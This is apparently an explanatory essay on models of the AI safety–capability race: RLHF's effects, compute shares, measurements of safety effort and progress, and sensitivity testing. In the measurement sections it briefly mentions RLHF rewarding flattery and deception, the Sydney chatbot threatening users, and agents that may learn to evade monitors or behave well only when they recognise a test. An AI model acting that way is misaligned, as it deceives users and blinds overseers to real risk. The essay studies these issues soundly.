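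The evidence on how much RLHF contributed was mixed. OpenAI had trained one model, text-davinci-002, on answers that people rated highly, and its successor, text-davinci-003, with full RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons that showed a real but modest improvement. But one user found ChatGPT far better at conversation than the older model, and others noted that the two davinci models might also differ in their training data. Microsoft then released a Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, that threatened and insulted users. Commenters guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, which the critic took as evidence that a sellable chatbot needed RLHF. Another commenter replied that Microsoft had simply trained it badly.

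A different commenter argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work had achieved nothing, and if not, he was responsible for its harm. Christiano answered that doing something sooner has effects even if others would have done it later, and that any harm still has to be weighed against the benefits. His answer is consistent with the first correction above, as long as both effects are counted over the same period.

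The safety benefit of starting early on RLHF was smaller than Christiano had hoped. He conceded that the more advanced methods he wanted to build on it needed models about a hundred times as large as he had expected. Researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and worked in the meantime on methods that suit smaller models. He also thought the case against safety-minded researchers' work on training language models was stronger than the case against their work on RLHF.

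Later evidence supports parts of both positions. In Ren and colleagues' study, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, which measure how well models satisfy human preferences, have correlations of 79 and 62 percent with capability, as Hendrycks and Mazeika's warning would suggest. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* lists flattery and an incentive to deceive among the technique's faults. Christiano had wanted realistic failures to study, and developers have since found and reduced several. But nobody has shown how much later this would have happened without his early work, so it is still uncertain whether that work did more good than harm.

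*The case for a negative alignment tax* regards techniques that help both safety and capability as an opportunity, because even companies that care only about profit will adopt them. This is an advantage if competition would otherwise lead companies to skip safety measures, but it also spreads the capability gain as widely as the safety gain.

### Whether to publish

Interpretability research studies the computations inside a model. It could reveal hidden goals, but it could also show developers how to make the model work better. Publishing the results lets more safety researchers use them and makes any capability gain available to every developer.

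Whether to publish a finding depends on how much publication adds to safety compared with capability. Suppose a finding saves one month on safety and half a month on capability if a company keeps it private, and three months and two months if the company publishes it. Publication adds two months on safety and one and a half on capability, so it helps. If publication instead raised the capability gain to three months, it would add two and a half months on capability, and the company should keep the finding private, even though the research would still be worth doing. A company can also share a finding only with trusted safety researchers, if it can keep the finding from leaking.

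*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) points out that better methods for controlling AI also help people who want to misuse it, a danger that counting months of progress leaves out. It proposes that every technical alignment paper include a short assessment of this risk.

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) calculates how much spillover a fund that pays for alignment research can tolerate. The limit is lower when more safety work remains and higher when the research yields more safety per unit of spillover. The fund would measure spillover using the correlation from Ren and colleagues, and support only projects safely below the limit. But a project with a low correlation can still give developers a valuable idea, so the fund would also need a more direct test of spillover.

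### Spillovers under a fixed rule

A regulator may have to divide a company's computing power between safety and capability research before knowing how large the spillovers are. Gan studies a regulator who sets constant shares without knowing which of 13 versions of safety research is true. In three of them, computing power used for safety also advances capability, a fifth as much as it would if used for capability research.

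In the main case, the regulator gives 14.5 percent of computing power to safety and leaves capability research at 50 percent. The risk is then 58.05 percent if the baseline version is true and 58.68 percent with a spillover, compared with 75 percent at full speed. By Gan's equations, the spillover makes capability research about 2 percent faster and ends takeoff about six days earlier. The spillover cancels less than 4 percent of the safety benefit.

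Not knowing about the spillover does much more harm. Because takeoff ends sooner, customers lose fewer services than the regulator had allowed for. A regulator who knew this could have taken more computing power from customers for safety research and lowered the risk to about 53 percent. In the three versions with spillovers, the fixed rule leaves up to 5.9 percentage points more risk than the best constant shares would. In the ten versions without spillovers, the difference is at most 0.15 percentage points, even if customers cannot use the computing power that capability research frees when takeoff ends.

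In Gan's model, the best response to this spillover is to do more safety research. This result depends on a regulator limiting the services customers lose and on the spillover staying inside one company. If rivals also received the capability gain, they would catch up with the leader sooner, a disadvantage that Gan's calculation leaves out.

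## Estimating how fast safety and capability effort are growing

To apply any of these models, a modeller needs to know how fast safety and capability are advancing. Most available figures measure effort instead, meaning the people, papers, money and computing power that go into research. Effort is easier to count than progress, but different ways of counting it give very different growth rates.

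### Researchers and papers

McAleese estimated the size of the AI safety field by listing the organisations known for such work and judging how many full-time staff each had. The 2022 count, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, found about 300 people in technical research and 100 in other work, such as policy. Its successor, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, found about 600 in technical research and 500 in other work. These totals imply that technical staff grew by 26 percent a year and other staff by 71 percent.

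Part of that growth may come from longer lists of organisations. An organisation missing from the 2022 count but included in 2025 looks like growth, even if its staff never changed. A commenter on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* named organisations McAleese had never come across. If the first count missed 100 technical researchers, the true growth rate for that group was 14 percent a year, not 26. Readers of the 2022 count, however, thought McAleese had overestimated the staff of several organisations and counted one person twice. EA Crux Project's *Field Building Analysis*, which draws on the 2025 count, gives growth rates since 2020 of 21 percent for technical staff and 30 percent for non-technical staff.

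The totals also depend on who counts as a safety researcher. EA Crux Project's *Safety Research & Resources* cites an estimate by the careers charity 80,000 Hours that several thousand people work on major AI risks, including researchers at large AI companies and universities. A count that left out the same proportion of people every year would underestimate the field's size but not its growth rate.

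Head counts also leave out the work that AI systems do. Anthropic's model Claude led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, and Claude investigated how people and AI had done them and graded the degree of automation. The estimate therefore relies on grading by the company's own model. But if the trend is even roughly right, research effort can grow quickly without new researchers.

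Effort can also be measured by counting published papers. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at Georgetown University, found in 2024 that the yearly number of AI safety papers had risen by 315 percent between 2017 and 2022, or about 33 percent a year. Safety papers still made up only about 2 percent of AI research. The count depends on which topics qualify as safety, and it gives a minor paper the same weight as a major one. Companies also keep much of their capability research secret, so safety's share of published papers can be higher than its share of all research.

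### Money and computing power

EA Crux Project estimates philanthropic funding for AI safety at $110–130 million in 2024. That excludes spending by AI companies, which may now be larger. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Josh You reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has been tripling each year. If half of Anthropic's $10 billion went to research, and 6 percent of that to safety, the company spent about $300 million on computing power for safety in three months.

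The 6 percent figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on September 17, 2026. It covers only the computing power that the company used for AI research and development during one week, July 13–20, so it doesn't measure growth. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) adds that research led by AI used about 12 percent. Gan notes that the safety figure relies on "best-effort" labels.

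Anthropic warned that safety research usually needs less computing power than training a frontier model, so safety's share of computing power does not measure its share of total effort. A team studying a finished model may have many people but use few chips. The company plans to give outside evaluators enough access to check such figures, and expects them to change if AI companies agree to slow down.

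The figures for customers come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on October 26 as a step towards selling shares to the public. From its accounts, Gan calculates that paying customers accounted for at most 38 percent of compute spending in 2025 and at most 27 percent in the first half of 2026. The rest, at least 62 percent and 73 percent respectively, covers research, model development, internal use and free users. These are shares of dollars, not chips, and the accounts do not list research separately. Anthropic says it assesses its computing power "on a total basis rather than by individual workload".

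The two sets of figures have different denominators, so combining them requires an assumption. Gan cites estimates that research took about 60 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025, three quarters of OpenAI's in 2024 and half of OpenAI's in 2025. If research still takes 60 percent at Anthropic, safety's 6 percent of research is 3.6 percent of the total. Gan's model assumes 5 percent of the total for safety and 50 percent for capability, which makes safety 9 percent of research. His model therefore starts with a larger share for safety than Anthropic's July figure.

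A fixed pledge of computing power to safety also becomes a smaller share of the total as a company's computing power grows. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote, over four years, 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence. If a company's computing power triples each year, its original stock is a ninth of the total after two years, so 20 percent of that stock is about 2 percent of the total.

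Better records could replace the rough labels. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log the purpose, user, model and data of each job on their chips. The companies would then classify each job as capability work or not and publish the totals. Dean and Larsen think a company under pressure could cheat under the basic version, but that stronger audits could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all computing power, the error could exceed Anthropic's safety share.

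### Why more effort may not mean more progress

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers shipped eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* cautions that the real productivity gain is unclear. Thomas Kwa of METR, which evaluates AI models independently of their developers, has studied what the extra code implies, though some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusions. Suppose research needs code and other work in fixed proportions, and each used to take half an engineer's time. Even instant coding could then at most double useful output. An eightfold rise in code suggests that engineers now write a lot of code that was not worth their time before. One reader reported that AI had helped colleagues test more product ideas, but they found good ones about as often as before.

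Research also has diminishing returns, and people disagree about how strong they are. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would require AI to help its staff roughly ten times as much as it did. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes this to mean that staff would have to work about 40 times as fast, and doubts that they would need to. It guesses that five times as fast would be enough, and understands the AI Futures Project's model to imply about eight. The last two columns below convert these estimates into elasticities, assuming constant elasticity.

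| Source of the estimate | Speed of work needed to double progress | Elasticity | Gain in progress if people work twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, as Redwood Research reads it | 40 times | 0.19 | 14 percent |
| AI Futures Project | 8 times | 0.33 | 26 percent |
| Redwood Research | 5 times | 0.43 | 35 percent |

These estimates are for AI progress in general. Nobody has measured the elasticity for safety research, so using the same value for safety and capability research is a further assumption.

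The growth of computing power raises a similar problem, because the same spending data are consistent with models that predict different rates of learning. If Anthropic's computing power quadruples each year and safety keeps a constant share, safety computing power quadruples too. In Gan's main model, this does not speed up learning, because learning depends on safety's share rather than the amount. If the half of learning that uses computing power instead grew with the square root of the amount, total learning would be 1.5 times as fast after one year and 2.5 times as fast after two.

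Some of the work that companies label as safety mainly serves their products. A filter that stops a chatbot from insulting customers helps the company but may do little to prevent a loss of human control. Suppose a company's safety budget doubles from 100 to 200, while the part that mainly serves products rises from 40 to 130. The rest grows only from 60 to 70, or 17 percent.

Growth rates can also mislead when the base is small. Suppose 1,000 people work on safety and 20,000 on capability, and the safety group grows by 40 percent a year while the capability group grows by 20 percent. In the first year, safety gains 400 people and capability gains 4,000.

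| Year | Safety researchers | Capability researchers | Gap | Safety relative to capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 20,000 | 19,000 | 5 percent |
| 5 | 5,400 | 49,800 | 44,400 | 11 percent |
| 10 | 28,900 | 123,800 | 94,900 | 23 percent |

Safety effort grows twice as fast as capability effort in percentage terms, but the absolute gap widens for 15 years, and safety effort takes 19 years to catch up. The implications for safety depend on the model. In the constant-rate deadline model, if progress is proportional to effort, safety's odds improve every year, even while the gap widens.

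Suppose instead that every ten years of work by capability researchers create one year of work for a safety researcher. The safety field then starts with half the people it needs. Unfinished work piles up for four and a half years, peaks at about 3,400 researcher-years, and is cleared only after about seven years. Safety does not need as many researchers as capability in this case, but its faster growth gives no protection against a catastrophe before the backlog is cleared.

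### How fast capability is advancing

For capability, researchers can measure results as well as effort. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* tracks the best score on an index of AI capabilities and finds that it began to rise 90 percent faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. On METR's measure, based on the length of tasks that AI can complete, progress sped up by 40 percent in October 2024.

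From August to October 2026, METR looked for a more recent change at Anthropic by examining the company's internal data, the benchmark scores of unreleased models and interviews with staff. It published the result in November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to a summary by the organisation Globaia, METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Because that baseline starts in March 2024, the doubling comes on top of almost all of the acceleration that Epoch AI found.

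METR would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. Its own guess, also very uncertain, is that AI caused about 80 percent of the speed-up, mainly by helping human researchers. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the estimate. The estimate also covers only one company and tasks with clear criteria for success, and progress may be slower on tasks with vaguer criteria.

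Doubling the speed of capability progress can more than double the hazard's growth rate. In the first example of a race, rising capability doubled the hazard every six months and safety research halved it every nine, so the hazard doubled every 18 months. If capability moves twice as fast and safety research does not speed up, the hazard doubles every four and a half months. With METR's lower and upper factors in place of two, it would double every 9.5 and 2.6 months respectively. If AI doubles the speed of both capability progress and safety research, the hazard doubles every nine months. To choose between these cases, a modeller needs to measure safety progress too.

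### Why nobody has an equivalent figure for safety

Researchers have tried several indirect measures of safety. One is scores on safety benchmarks, but about half of the benchmarks Ren and colleagues studied largely track capability. Leike compared how often successive models misbehaved in tests. METR's *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025) describes plans to study how the effectiveness of automated monitoring changes with scale, and to start tracking unintended behaviour by AI models over time. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) assesses the company's own progress towards several goals, one of which is that "the technical problems of AI safety are solved".

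Anthropic also publishes data from its monitoring of AI agents. According to IT之家, the company analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August 2026 and found that its real-time monitor had blocked about one in 47,000. A separate system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and people review the 50 or so with the highest priority.

If the share of blocked actions falls by half next year, the models may have become safer, the monitor may have become less sensitive, users may have given the agents easier tasks, or the agents may have learned to avoid detection. Even if the models do misbehave half as often, the risk of catastrophe may not have halved, because it may come from rare plans that have little to do with everyday misbehaviour.

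Counting catastrophes directly doesn't help either. If the hazard is constant and no catastrophe happens for n months, people can be 95 percent confident only that the monthly hazard is below about 3/n. Showing that it is below 1 percent would take 25 years without a catastrophe, and showing that it is below 0.1 percent would take 250 years. AI changes far too quickly for the hazard to stay constant that long.

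Gan therefore proposes measuring how much particular safety work reduces assessors' estimates of the hazard. Suppose independent assessors put a system's hazard at 1 percent a month before a three-month safety project and 0.8 percent after it. The hazard is proportional to e^(−S), where S is safety knowledge, so the project has added ln(1/0.8), or about 0.22, to S. That is about 0.074 a month. Gan's model assumes 0.086 a month for a company's ordinary safety research.

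With this method, assessors need to be right only about the ratio between their estimates. If they always overestimate the hazard by a factor of ten, they would report 10 and 8 percent and get the same result. But the ratio will be wrong if the project merely hides the danger from them, for instance by training a model to behave well when it recognises a test. The assessors would also have to judge which gains will last when stronger models arrive.

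### Filling the gap with judgment

Without such measurements, modellers work backwards from expert judgment, as Gan did with the AI Futures Project's figures of 75 and 40 percent. The table applies a simpler version of his calculation to three possible opinions about how much an extra year of safety research would help. This version ignores the danger of that year itself.

| Expected risk after an extra year, starting from 75 percent | Hazard removed by a month of research | Time to halve the hazard |
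|---|---|---|
| 60 percent | 3.4 percent | 20 months |
| 40 percent | 8.0 percent | 8.3 months |
| 20 percent | 14 percent | 4.6 months |

Two experts could easily answer 20 and 60 percent, which would make safety research more than four times as productive in one model as in the other. Asking more people does not necessarily solve the problem. METR (2026) reviewed a risk report in which Anthropic had relied on a survey of how staff used its models, and found that the answers provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It criticised the survey's small sample and the coarseness and framing of its questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers. Questions about an extra year of safety research are even harder, because nobody can check the answers afterwards.

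Modellers can still reasonably use a judgment as an input if they label it as one and show how other values would change the results. But readers could mistake a figure such as "capabilities are three years ahead of safety" for a measurement. Supporting that figure would require knowing how much safety knowledge today's AI requires, how much exists and how fast it is growing, and nobody has measured any of these. For example, if the shortfall is 1.5 units, safety is three years behind if researchers add half a unit a year, but a year and a half behind if they add one.

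A figure for how many years safety lags behind capability is easy to calculate from data on effort. If safety gets 6 percent of a company's research computing power and capability gets the other 94 percent, capability gets almost 16 times as much. If computing power quadruples every year and the shares stay constant, capability research had as much computing power about two years ago as safety research has today, so safety appears to be "two years behind". If computing power only tripled each year, the same shares would put safety two and a half years behind. Slower growth in computing power therefore lengthens the lag, even though nothing about the safety of AI has changed.

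## Testing which assumptions change the answer

A modeller who cannot measure how fast safety knowledge grows can still find out which conclusions depend on that rate. One way is to change the assumptions of a model small enough to solve by hand, first one at a time and then together. The model below is invented for illustration, and its percentages are not forecasts.

Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 at a constant speed u, so it reaches level F after F/u years. Without protection, danger grows as e^(aF). Safety knowledge is

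S = s₀t + s₁F

where s₀ is what researchers learn from time and s₁ is what they learn from stronger models. State risk is h per year and step risk is k per unit of capability, both multiplied by e^(aF − S).

A small advance dF takes dF/u years, so it adds (h/u + k) × e^(aF − S) × dF to the cumulative hazard. Because t = F/u, the exponent aF − S equals bF, where

b = a − s₁ − s₀/u

Adding up the hazard from F = 0 to F = 1 gives

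H = (h/u + k) × (e^b − 1)/b

The first factor measures exposure, and b measures how much faster danger grows than protection. If b is 0, the two grow equally fast, so the hazard is the same at every level and H = h/u + k.

### Slower development and faster safety research

Suppose a = 3, so unprotected danger grows about 20-fold, and full speed is u = 1, so the advance takes a year. In the mixed version of the model, s₀ = s₁ = 1 and h = k = 0.1. Then b = 1 and H = 0.2 × 1.72 = 0.34, which gives a risk of 29 percent. The other two versions have the same risk at full speed, but they differ in where safety knowledge or danger comes from.

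| Version | Full speed | Half speed | Quarter speed | Full speed, safety learning 20 percent faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed (s₀ = s₁ = 1, h = k = 0.1) | 29 percent | 26 percent | 19 percent | 24 percent |
| Learning only from stronger models (s₀ = 0, s₁ = 2, h = k = 0.1) | 29 percent | 40 percent | 58 percent | 24 percent |
| Step risk only (s₀ = s₁ = 1, h = 0, k = 0.2) | 29 percent | 18 percent | 8 percent | 24 percent |

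In the mixed version, halving the speed doubles the exposure to state risk, which raises the first factor from 0.2 to 0.3. The extra year also gives researchers time to learn, which lowers the second factor from 1.72 to 1. These effects nearly cancel, so the risk falls by three percentage points. If researchers learn only from stronger models, the slowdown raises the risk, because the second factor stays at 1.72. The risk falls further than in the mixed version if all the danger is step risk, since the first factor then stays at 0.2.

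Safety learning that is 20 percent faster lowers b from 1 to 0.6 in all three versions, but the results match only because total learning at full speed is 2 in each. Whatever the numbers, more safety knowledge lowers the hazard at every level of capability, as long as speed and precautions stay the same. The numbers do affect how large the benefit is. If total learning were 0.2 instead of 2, and a were lowered to 1.2 to keep the starting risk at 29 percent, the same 20 percent improvement would reduce the risk by only about half a percentage point.

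### When slowing down starts to help

The formula also gives a rule for small slowdowns. Developing 1 percent more slowly adds 1 percent to the state risk, but it also delays every level and so gives researchers more time before each one. The slowdown lowers the total risk if

s₀ × average date of the danger > state risk's share of the hazard

In the mixed version, the danger comes on average 0.58 years after the start and half of it is state risk, so the left side is 0.58 and the right side is 0.5. If total learning stays at 2, the two sides are equal when s₀ is about 0.86. A small slowdown therefore helps only if more than 43 percent of safety learning comes from time.

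A large slowdown can have the opposite effect from a small one. If s₀ is 0.8 and s₁ is 1.2, slowing development by a tenth raises the risk very slightly, while halving the speed lowers it from 29.1 to 28.3 percent. A modeller who tests only small changes would miss the reduction in risk.

Gan finds a similar switch in the larger model of how a company divides its computing power. At the fitted productivity of safety research, the learning gained by slowing capability research outweighs the added exposure by more than five to one. The slowdown adds hazard only if safety research is less than 16.3 percent as productive as the fitted value. Gan's conclusion would therefore survive a large error in this estimate, but the main version of the model also assumes that all safety learning comes from time.

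### Changing several assumptions together

*Five ways to ensure that models serve society* (Saltelli, Bammer and colleagues, 2020) recommends varying every uncertain number and equation at the same time. It notes that an early COVID-19 model predicted 510,000 deaths in the United Kingdom without countermeasures, with an uncertainty range of 410,000 to 550,000 that came from varying just one parameter. Some of the same researchers found that estimates of how much land farmers will irrigate vary more than fivefold when all the main uncertainties are included.

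The small model has the same problem. The next table shows the risk at half speed under nine combinations of assumptions, all of which give a risk of 29 percent at full speed.

| Share of safety learning that comes from time | All step risk | Half step, half state | All state risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 percent | 40 percent | 50 percent |
| Half | 18 percent | 26 percent | 33 percent |
| All | 12 percent | 17 percent | 22 percent |

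If we start from the middle of the table and change only the source of learning, the risk ranges from 17 to 40 percent. If we change only the kind of danger, it ranges from 18 to 33 percent, and if we change both, from 12 to 50 percent. Slowing down lowers the risk in five of the nine combinations, but nobody knows how likely each combination is, so we can't conclude from this count that slowing down probably helps.

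The date when the danger ends can matter as much. The small model, like Gan's main one, counts danger only until capability reaches 1. If state risk continues after that and researchers keep learning at the rate s₀, the cumulative hazard increases by h × e^b/s₀. In the mixed version, the risk is then 46 percent at full speed and 33 percent at half speed, so slowing down lowers it by 13 percentage points instead of three. If researchers learn only from stronger models, catastrophe becomes certain at any speed, because nothing reduces the danger once capability stops rising.

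Assuming that step risk is the same at any speed can also produce surprising results. In Gan's paper on risk ceilings, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 percentage points even if safety research achieves nothing. Waiting with a weak model adds only 0.028 to the cumulative hazard. After the pause, the company has more computing power, so it passes through the dangerous later levels faster and avoids 0.201 of state risk.

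### Where faster safety research stops helping

In the first table, faster safety research always lowers the risk because the developer does not respond to it. The alternative assumption is that the developer speeds up when safety learning becomes 20 percent faster. The last column uses the mixed version, except that the danger of each step doubles when speed doubles.

| Speed after the safety gain | Mixed | Learning only from stronger models | Step risk only | Mixed, with faster steps more dangerous |
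|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 24 percent | 24 percent | 24 percent | 24 percent |
| 1.5 times | 25 percent | 20 percent | 29 percent | 31 percent |
| Twice | 25 percent | 19 percent | 32 percent | 38 percent |

With step risk only, developing 1.5 times as fast cancels the safety gain. In the mixed version, no increase in speed can cancel it, because the developer spends less time exposed to state risk. That result depends on state risk ending when capability reaches 1. If it continues, developing about 2.7 times as fast cancels the gain. If faster steps are more dangerous, developing about 1.36 times as fast is enough.

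Risk compensation can also mean that the developer takes less care. If dropping precautions raises both h and k by 25 percent, the safety gain disappears in all three original versions.

With a capability spillover, extra safety work raises u directly. This has the same effect as a decision to speed up, so the table covers spillovers too. When step risk is the only risk, a small improvement in safety learning fails to lower it if the percentage increase in capability speed is at least twice the percentage improvement in safety learning.

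In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan finds that when safety research becomes more productive, racing companies cancel at most about a third of the benefit. When Gan lowers productivity to three quarters of its fitted value, the companies put 95 percent of their computing power into capability research, and the risk is 89 percent. At half the fitted value, Gan finds no equilibrium in which all the companies make the same choice. The one-third estimate therefore covers only part of the plausible range of productivity.

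### A procedure for testing a race model

1. Vary the source of safety learning and the kind of danger first, because they determine whether slowing down helps. Include a case in which safety follows its own timetable, since that can also reverse the case for faster economic growth.
2. Let developers and rivals respond to the policy. Allow them to change speed and precautions, and let safety work speed up capability.
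3. Change when the danger ends, how much knowledge carries over to stronger models, and how the danger of a step depends on speed.
4. Vary the uncertain inputs together, and try large policy changes as well as small ones.
5. State what stays fixed. If safety learning in the mixed version falls to zero and the dangers stay the same, the full-speed risk rises from 29 to 72 percent. If the modeller instead rescales the dangers to match an expert's estimate of 29 percent, the full-speed risk does not change. The first calculation describes less productive research, and the second describes experts who agree about the risk but not about its causes.

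The modeller should then report the full range of results and the values at which the recommendation changes, such as the 43 percent share of learning in the mixed version. Testing several policies also shows which ones are least sensitive to the assumptions. Across ten versions of safety research, Gan finds that fixed minimum shares of computing power for safety and customers lower the risk by 15 to 71 percentage points. A ceiling on monthly risk can raise the risk by as much as 24 points or lower it by as much as 74.

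A report should also include the cases in which the model stops working, because leaving them out would make the results look more robust than they are. In Gan's racing model, for example, no strength of competition for the prize can produce the assumed speed if takeoff is shorter than about 13 months or the full-speed risk is below about 12 percent.

Programming errors and weak assumptions can matter more than the uncertainty a modeller reports. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, relied partly on a model of when AI would surpass human programmers. The blogger titotal criticised this model in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, and the group then corrected several problems. According to its *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the corrections moved one median date from August 2027 to November 2029. That 27-month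 shift is more than twice the longest delay that Gan's regulator allows.

### Signs that a conclusion was built in

Some conclusions follow from how an equation is set up, whatever values the remaining inputs take. In the small model, slowing down can never add risk if h = 0, and can never reduce it if s₀ = 0. A reader can check for this by asking whether any plausible input would reverse the result.

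The shape of a curve can have the same effect. In one growth curve in the *AI 2027* model, each doubling of the length of tasks that AI can complete takes 10 percent less time than the last. If the first doubling takes six months, infinitely many doublings fit into five years, so AI reaches any finite task length by then. *The practical value of flawed models* finds the curve suspicious and reports running the code with its probability set to about zero. Switching off an assumption like this shows how much the forecast depends on it.

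A modeller can also build in a conclusion by fitting an input to the result, as Gan did in attributing most of the race to the prize. Gan points out that changing the size of the prize and then refitting the model to the same speed cannot test that attribution. A better test is to halve the prize's share of the industry's value while keeping the strength of the contest fixed. The companies then put 8 percent of their computing power into capability research instead of 50 percent, and the risk falls from 75 to 49 percent. Removing the contest first still accounts for 86 percent of the difference between racing and a common rule, down from 91 percent.

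Pfleiderer (2020), in *Chameleons*, warns against applying a model's conclusions to the real economy without enough scrutiny when its assumptions are doubtful. He wants modellers to check assumptions against reality before using a model to judge policy. Hatcher and Minford (2023), in *Chameleon models in economics*, reply that researchers should test such models rigorously against data instead of rejecting them for their assumptions. Nobody can test a predicted probability of AI catastrophe that way, so Pfleiderer's check matters more here than in most of economics. But researchers can test parts of a race model, for instance by measuring whether companies deploy sooner after a safety improvement, or how much safety teams learn during months when no stronger model arrives.
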